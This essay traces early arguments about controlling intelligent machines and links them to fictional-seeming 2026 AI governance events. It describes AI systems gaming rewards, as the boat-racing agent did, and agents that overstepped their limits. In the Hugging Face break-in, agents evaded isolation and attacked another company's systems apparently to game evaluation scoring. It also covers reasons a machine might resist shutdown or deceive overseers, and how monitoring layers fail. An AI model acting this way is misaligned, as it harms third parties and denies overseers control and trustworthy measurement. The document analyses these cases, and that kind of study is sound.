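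In the previous chapter, Berkeley had imagined a machine that would help physicians treat neuroses. It would show the patient films, ask him questions and choose the next question based on his answers. A device like a lie detector might record how tense he was, and he might be able to see the record before deciding whether to show it to his physician. Berkeley did not propose using this machine against prejudice, but he wanted a public body that would study robot machines, educate people about them and exercise some control. He described it as an atomic energy commission, a bacterial defence commission, a mental health commission and a robot machine commission "all rolled into one".

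This part of Berkeley's plan comes closest to controlling people. The members of a commission that both licenses machines and treats attitudes have to decide which attitudes are diseases. Berkeley's test was to compare a statement with the scientific view, but that would have been little help in deciding whether to trust the Soviet Union.

Berkeley could not think of any organisation with both the vision and the strength for the job. Part of the United Nations might have some of the vision, but it had no power. Von Neumann made much the same point in 1955 as a reason to give up on a world authority, while Berkeley asked individuals to take on more responsibility until somebody created one.

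### The loyalty investigations and the locksmith

The authorities were meanwhile investigating Berkeley's own loyalties. *Edmund Berkeley and the Social Responsibility of Computer Professionals* (Longo, 2015) devotes a chapter to national security investigations between 1948 and 1955. Longo obtained his FBI file, and one of her headings, "Defense Against Unnamed Sources", suggests that he had to answer accusations from people he could not identify. Her earlier *On the Procrustean Bed* (Longo, 2013) gives his case as an example of hearings that officials held out of public view. Berkeley's remarks about world loyalty were risky to publish in 1949, whether or not the investigators had read them.

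Berkeley described the effect himself in 1955, in a report for the 25th anniversary of his Harvard class. Because of Senator Joseph McCarthy and others who promoted "guilt by association", he wrote, "I don't speak out as freely as I used to." This is good evidence of self-censorship, although he blamed the political climate and did not mention his own investigation. He still voiced some political opinions, adding that the Russians would never start a shooting war with the United States. But when a society frightens its computer experts into saying less, it loses some of the free criticism that Wiener thought it needed.

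He also avoided secret work. In 1952 he wrote that people like him did not wish to be "contaminated with classified information". The IEEE Computer Society's *Edmund C. Berkeley* connects this remark with his pacifism.

By 1958 Berkeley was speaking out more. Writing as Neil Macdonald in *Computers and Automation*, the magazine he published, he asked what responsibility scientists had for their inventions. About half of the readers who replied did not think the subject concerned them. He answered with a story in which a stranger offers a locksmith a large fee to open a safe, but will not say whose it is and insists on blindfolding him. The locksmith reasons that the stranger would only find somebody else, and takes the job. The safe contains a guidance system for flying weapons, which the stranger uses to threaten the world.

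Berkeley argued that a locksmith must make sure his customer has a right to open a safe, and must take more care when the contents are more valuable. He thought computer scientists who designed guidance for nuclear missiles had the same duty. This is a good answer to the excuse that somebody else would do the work, because a locksmith who helps a burglar is guilty however many other locksmiths were available. But the computer scientists' customer was usually their own government, which had a legal right to build missiles, and this weakens the comparison. Berkeley appealed to the Nuremberg trials, where the judges had convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war, but the American government said its missiles were there to prevent a war. The comparison therefore supports a duty to ask questions but does not establish when scientists should refuse the work.

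In June 1958 Berkeley asked the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society he had helped to found, to appoint a committee on these questions, and it did so that September. The chairman, Saul Gorn, thought the association had a purely scientific function and should explore what computers could do, regardless of whether other people used them well or badly. Berkeley wanted to judge the uses and oppose those that led to widespread death, unemployment or the loss of democratic freedoms. Longo recounts that Berkeley was still making this argument in 1972, when he denounced military work at the association's anniversary dinner and several prominent members walked out.

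### Turing and the power switch

Berkeley worried about the people who would control the machines, while Alan Turing expected the machines to take control. Magazine readers already knew the idea of machines taking over. Time's *The Thinking Machine* asked whether machines might come to rule "without seeming to rule", and reported a joke from the Harvard laboratory where Berkeley had worked. Engineers there said they blamed the machine when it behaved badly, but called it a tool built by clever humans when it did well.

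In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing (1951) asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible. Such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI, includes the talk as a statement of how quickly machine intelligence might lead to machine rule.

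Turing did not explain why machines that think better than people would take control. To do so, they would need some aim that control would serve and some way of acting on the world. A chess champion, for example, does not rule the other players. Wiener later supplied part of the explanation by describing machines that pursue goals their owners have chosen badly and that act too fast for anyone to stop.

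Turing thought the danger would probably arrive within a thousand years, if it came at all, but he offered no remedy. In another BBC talk that May he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments". He did not consider whether this would work, and said only that people would feel greatly humbled even if it kept the machines subservient. Nor did he recommend destroying most machines, as the Erewhonians do in Butler's novel to protect themselves. He suggested that intellectuals who feared for their jobs would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

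Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the vision as comic-strip material, while others have read it as satire of intellectuals who thought themselves irreplaceable. Turing may well have been both joking and sincere, but neither reading provides a policy for controlling machines.

### Good's oracle

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, explained how machines might overtake people so quickly. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he argued that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, engineers could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and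 more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than ever before. Good thus supplied a mechanism for the approaching "singularity" that Ulam had written about without explaining how it would happen.

Good thought that the machines could make useful suggestions about politics and economics. He wrote that they would need to do so "to compensate for the problems created by their own existence". They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the efficient robots they designed would put people out of work. In the next contribution to the volume, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job.

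Berkeley had suggested something similar in 1949, when he wrote that computers could calculate how much industry had to pay in wages for consumers to buy what it produced. But he expected people to choose the goal, as they set a thermostat. Good's machines would propose policies to people who understood much less than the machines did, and who would therefore have been in nearly the same position as the people who obeyed Ashby's unintelligible instructions. Good joked that the advice would be effective if it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", but such boxes would make bad advice just as persuasive.

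Using the machines to fix problems they caused also makes it harder to stop using them. Suppose the machines cure a disease, the population doubles, and only the machines can run the farms that feed the extra people. The government can still switch the machines off, but half the population may then starve, so the operators have lost most of their control.

Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, or oracle, under United Nations control, because rival oracles might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. In this scenario the machines themselves decide to merge, so the United Nations could hardly claim to control the resulting oracle. Good also gave no argument that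 two machines built to defend rival states would agree to merge.

He did notice that a machine might have interests of its own. A selfish machine might refuse to design a better one that would replace it, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead. This would remove its reason to refuse, but giving a selfish machine what it wants is a strange way to try to control it.

Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978 but admitted that he might be wrong. He also wrote in a note that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected learning machines to make many such decisions. He had first made the point in 1959 in Berkeley's magazine, a year before Wiener's article in *Science*.

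### A machine docile enough to help

Good's most famous statement comes from a longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which writers usually date to 1965. The paper begins with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

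People often quote the sentence without this condition. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* includes it, but the quotation on a Roanoke College course page ends just before it. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We* adds that quotations almost always omit the opening sentence about survival too. Good gave control little space. None of his section headings mentions it, and most concern memory, meaning and groups of brain cells.

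The condition assumes much of the control that people would need to establish. A machine that honestly explains how to control it, and then lets people do so, is already under control in the most important respect. People need the method for a machine that is not docile, but such a machine may refuse to answer or give a false answer that leaves it free.

The engineers could not tell from the answer which kind of machine they had. Suppose they think there is an even chance that it is docile. A docile machine would certainly give them a convincing plan, and one trying to escape control would do so nine times in ten, since it is cleverer than they are. A convincing plan should therefore raise their estimate that the machine is docile only from 50 to about 53 per cent. The test becomes useful only if the engineers can often recognise a bad plan, which gets harder as the machine becomes more intelligent.

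A docile machine must also know how it can be controlled. It might sincerely recommend a method that does not work, or there may be no reliable method. If it designs a successor, the successor must be docile too. If each of 50 successive machines has a 99 per cent chance of being docile, the chance that all of them are is only about 60 per cent.

Good's condition still has some value, because an answer is sometimes much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 54,173,879 is tedious, but anyone can check in a minute that 7,919 and 6,841 do. If a machine could give a plan for control in a form that people could check like this, they would not have to trust the machine. They could also ask earlier, less intelligent machines for help, while they could still judge the advice. But a plan for control is a claim about how a machine will behave in situations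 nobody has tried, which is much harder to check than a multiplication. The early machines are also useful only if people take the time to learn from them, but Good had opened his paper by urging people to hurry.

Good later changed his mind about the need to build ultraintelligent machines soon. In *Our Final Invention*, the writer James Barrat quotes a note that Good wrote about himself in 1998. By then Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

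## How these arguments recur in AI governance

By 1998 Good thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies similarly argued to the United States government that no company or country could slow AI development alone. They may have got the idea from Good, from somebody who had read him, or from their own experience of working in a competitive industry.

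### Influence, resemblance and hindsight

A later author who cites an earlier one at least knew the text, and the influence is documented. Without a citation, their arguments may be similar only because they faced the same problem. Citations are an imperfect test of influence, since some authors add them after making up their minds and nobody cites everything they have read.

*John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, a post on an internet forum, quotes the closing lines of von Neumann's 1955 essay and remarks that they sound very much like AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This link is documented but weak, because researchers were already working on alignment when the post drew the comparison. The post also repeats a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander, that the lines sound like the smartest man in the world admitting he isn't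 sure what to do.

Hindsight can make an old text look like a forecast. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told the outcome judged it to have been more likely than people who weren't told. Readers also quote selectively. If a writer makes 30 loose predictions, each with a one-in-five chance of fitting something that happens in the next seventy years, about six will fit by luck, and people will remember those six. Readers today quote von Neumann's suggestion that carbon dioxide might be warming the world, but not his suggestion that energy might soon be as free as air.

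The objection is strongest against vague statements such as von Neumann's call for "patience, flexibility, intelligence", which no event could refute. Wiener's prediction of mass unemployment by 1969 was specific enough to be tested, and it proved wrong. The objection is weaker against arguments, which do not have to predict anything. Wiener argued that people cannot correct a machine if it acts faster than they can understand it. Readers can check the premises of that argument for a particular machine, even one he did not foresee.

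### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would follow if people could survive only under the kind of world authority that von Neumann thought rival nations would never create.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at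 stake, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

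Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and the government could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal.

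The danger comes from the size of the population. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If the police stop 99 per cent of them, more than 80 still get through, and each may destroy a city. The police would have to stop at least about 99.99 per cent to bring the expected number who get through below one.

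Von Neumann worried mainly about governments, which Bostrom also considers. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" case, a new technology lets whichever state attacks first escape retaliation, so fear alone may start a war. Von Neumann had similar fears about nuclear weapons. In a note, Bostrom offers a possible real example, a race to build superintelligent machines in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or let a less careful rival overtake it.

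Bostrom agrees with von Neumann that nobody can stop technology in general, but he thinks people can sometimes discourage one line of research. His example is laser enrichment of uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper and bomb factories much easier to hide. He would also slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, even if both will eventually arrive. Suppose that a weapon arrives five years before the defence against it, and each unprotected year carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 59 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years raises it to 81 per cent. Von Neumann would have counted this delay as a failed separation, because it did not last.

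### The case for surveillance and its dangers

Delay does not help if no defence is possible. Bostrom concludes that, for easy nukes, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an attack. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would cost roughly $1.1 trillion annually. A world authority would also have to compel unwilling states to watch their own people.

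Bostrom's argument is conditional. He calls the hypothesis a reason in favour of surveillance and global government, but declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. People who cite him as proposing the Panopticon leave out the condition. However, he suggests that governments may need to build the system before the condition is met and keep most of it switched off, because a dangerous discovery might leave them only days or hours to act.

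Von Neumann's objection was that the authority presupposes the peace it is meant to bring. Bostrom partly agrees, pointing out that several decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. But he draws the opposite practical conclusion, that people should strengthen global institutions early because they cannot improvise them in a crisis. He also notes that one dominant superpower could in theory impose the rules without anyone's agreement. This avoids the circularity only by assuming that one power is already dominant, and a rival that saw such dominance coming might attack first. Such a plan is close to the preventive war that Blair said von Neumann favoured in 1950.

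The more serious objections concern abuse. Bostrom himself warns that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, majorities could impose their views on everyone, and people who felt watched would become cautious and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. He proposes requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the system, but leaves open whether this is achievable in practice. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version, doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

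Even honest officials would harm many people by mistake. Suppose the Panopticon flags 99 per cent of the 8,000 attackers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. It would then flag about 8 million innocent people, or about a thousand for every attacker. Bostrom guesses that after the loss of a few great cities the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The system would have to flag a tenth as many innocent people to meet even that standard.

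Wiener's account of homeostasis adds an objection that better software cannot remove. The rulers would receive information about everyone, but frightened citizens would send back very little criticism of them. The two arguments about a world authority resemble each other, but no citation connects them. Bostrom's reference list names neither Wiener nor von Neumann, although his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had quoted a remark about bombing attributed to von Neumann.

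### Pacing AI without a world government

The proposals of 2026 are much more modest. "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement, called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately steering the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. It did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI itself was vaguer. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said it believed the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

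In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

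Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

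Companies need verification to slow down together because each has a reason to cheat. Axios compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1. According to Fortune (2026), a workable slowdown would need tools that can verify it is happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

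Evaluators can help even if they have no power to punish. Suppose a company that secretly returns to full speed gains half a month on its rivals for every month it goes undetected. It would be six months ahead if nobody noticed for a year, but only about two weeks ahead if evaluators noticed within a month, and its rivals could then speed up too. Barnard and colleagues relied on the same idea in 1946, when they wanted any seizure of an atomic plant to give other nations plenty of warning.

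Checking a foreign country is much harder, because it may have an undeclared laboratory. Inspectors could start with the specialised chips used to train AI models. Few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, so chips offer inspectors some of the advantages of uranium. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. If the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 3,700 in three years. A finished model is even easier to hide, since anyone who has the file can copy it. Inspectors would also face the difficulty that Berkeley overlooked in 1949, because a chip used to train a forbidden model looks just like one used to answer customers' questions.

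The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to the letter by recommending that the American government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also wanted different countries' national AI institutes to develop the verification technology together. In the same report it urged Congress to ensure that companies could build data centres in America, so it was preparing for restraint without yet asking for any.

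The politics of a slowdown were discouraging. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China could not use a slowdown to overtake the United States. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and quoted the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The Chinese objection is fair if a slowdown would require the country that is behind to stop before it catches up. Soviet diplomats made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan.

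In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He welcomed a new hotline on which China and the United States could report AI incidents. Von Neumann would probably have recognised both the refusal to halt and the small practical step, but this similarity does not show that Amodei drew on him. Unlike von Neumann, Amodei thinks restraint can start without worldwide enforcement, with a few companies and governments slowing down first. His view becomes less plausible as more companies become able to build the most advanced models.

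### Russell's use of Wiener

Wiener's influence is easier to document. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses Wiener's 1960 *Science* article in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He quotes its warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose and calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and because his wish was granted exactly, his food turned to gold too.

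The citation shows that Russell knew and used the argument, but his concern didn't depend on Wiener. The textbook he published with Peter Norvig in 1995 already ended with the question of what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Russell took a diagnosis from Wiener and added two things to it.

One of these arguments is a reply to Samuel's objection that machines have no will. Russell points out that a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone has switched it off. A sufficiently capable robot therefore has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even without a fear of death or any goal beyond fetching the coffee. This supplies a reason for machines to resist control, which was missing from Wiener's comparison with the Greek slave.

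Russell's proposed remedy is for designers to stop giving machines fixed goals. A machine should instead aim to satisfy people's preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed why such a machine might let people switch it off.

Suppose a robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the average result is +2. If it waits for an owner who knows the plan's value, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, which raises the average to +6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch to her. If it is certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting.

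The result depends on the owner's judgement. If she chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* on average. At an error rate of 30 per cent this is 3, so the robot should still wait. Above 40 per cent it is less than 2, the average value of acting without waiting, so the robot serves her better by ignoring her. If she has to decide before she can understand the plan, she is only guessing and will be wrong half the time. Russell's remedy for a badly chosen purpose therefore works only if people have enough time, which was Wiener's other condition.

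Programs have pursued scores in ways their designers did not want. In 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, then colleagues at OpenAI, described a program they had trained on a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

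### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 was more harmful. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without being asked to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

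METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Axios described the attack as an attempt to score higher. If Axios is right, the attack closely fits Wiener's argument about goals. OpenAI wanted to know how capable and how safe its agents were, and a score is only a proxy for that. An agent that attacks the scoring system may raise its score while making the score useless as a measurement.

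It also fits his argument about time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point, but it had little reason to until it knew they were responsible. One person reading the agents' messages and files at one a minute, eight hours a day, would have needed about 146 days. Only another machine could have read them fast enough, and people would then have had to trust its summary.

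The engineers had planned for agents acting alone and tried to keep them apart, but the agents found a way to communicate. Wiener had expected "failsafe" devices to fail in this way.

Amodei's account is more dramatic than METR's figures require. He wrote that the agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is an untested forecast by the head of a competing company. He also admitted that no one was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and Anthropic had had less severe incidents of its own.

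Samuel would have blamed the people who built the agents, told them to attack things and failed to contain them. Romero thought it irrelevant whether such hacks came from uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence across the industry. The public needs protection in either case, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Better security may be enough if the laboratory was careless, but if capable agents tend to find routes that careful engineers miss, their makers also have to limit how much the agents can do before somebody checks. The incident supports Wiener's claim that machines can do harm before people understand what is happening, though one case is very little evidence of how often this will occur.

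### Scientists, employees and company pauses

Wiener hoped that scientists would refuse harmful work and that unions would bargain over machines. His appeal to scientists has a documented legacy. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the American government on computing for its planned missile defence system, because he believed that nobody could make the software trustworthy. Two years later Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an organisation that opposed the military's reliance on computers, gave him the first of its Norbert Wiener Awards. The award's name shows that the organisation saw itself as following Wiener, but not that Wiener influenced Parnas's decision to resign.

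Other protests resemble Wiener's only in part. In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to a military contract for software that analysed drone footage. Google did not renew the contract, and other companies took over the work. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Most signatories of the July letter stayed in their jobs and asked their government to act, so they sought public control without refusing to do the work.

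These employees have more bargaining power than Wiener's car workers had, because few people can do their jobs. Amodei has tried to use this power by telling recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice, and compares the effect with Adam Smith's invisible hand. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the method but warned that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever they think it wants to hear. He also objected that a race to the top does little good if the standard at the top is far too low. The bargaining power may not last, since the companies are automating the research that gives these employees their value, which could leave them in the same position as Wiener's car workers.

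Companies can also restrain themselves. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later described a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. The Associated Press reported another pause in late September. A company can stop its own computers faster than any government could, and it knows more about them. But these pauses came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI alone decided when to end each one.

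In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that people like Amodei should not hold this power, even if their concern is genuine. Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepted Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom and concluded that regulation had to change the companies' incentives. Wiener had said much the same about factory owners. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also benefit if they do, because a slowdown can preserve its lead.

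### A voluntary accord and binding law

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that they signed voluntarily and took on no new legal duty. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reported that Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

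The one-page accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to get into other systems in ways nobody intended. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports from both and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor and that the accord contains no single testing method.

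The four layers offer less protection than their number suggests. If each missed 30 per cent of dangerous faults, independently of the others, fewer than 1 per cent would get past all four. But three of the layers mostly examine the results of the fourth, the company's own monitoring. If those three can catch only faults that the monitoring recorded, the full 30 per cent get through. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help, because they could watch the training themselves rather than read about it.

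A company that picks its own auditor may pick a lenient one. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, and in 2000 Enron had paid it more for other services than for the audit. Wiener would have asked who receives the reports that are meant to correct the company. Under the accord they go to the company's board, so the public can remain as uninformed as it was about a secret weapon. Still, the accord gives employees and journalists a written promise to hold the companies to, and its signatories left open the possibility of making parts of it law.

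California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law lets the public decide how fast a company may develop its next model. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. The European maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of $40 billion a year could pay $1.2 billion.

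Amodei's November essay went further. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also control the pace of the most advanced AI generally and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people. In September he had said that legislation takes time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, but he admitted that some agreements between them would be legally difficult without the government's support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers, so even companies that want to slow down together may need a public body's permission.

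A legal limit on the speed of AI development has to define speed. Lawmakers can limit the computing power used in training, which inspectors can measure, but better training methods will weaken that limit over time. Lawmakers can also limit how much research AI does without human approval, which is closer to Wiener's concern, but inspectors must then rely on the company's records and on approvals that busy employees may give without reading what they approve. Either limit would need regular revision, and a fixed national rule could prevent states from making stricter ones. Mowshowitz noted that Amodei opposed broad preemption of this kind and presented his five principles as a minimum.
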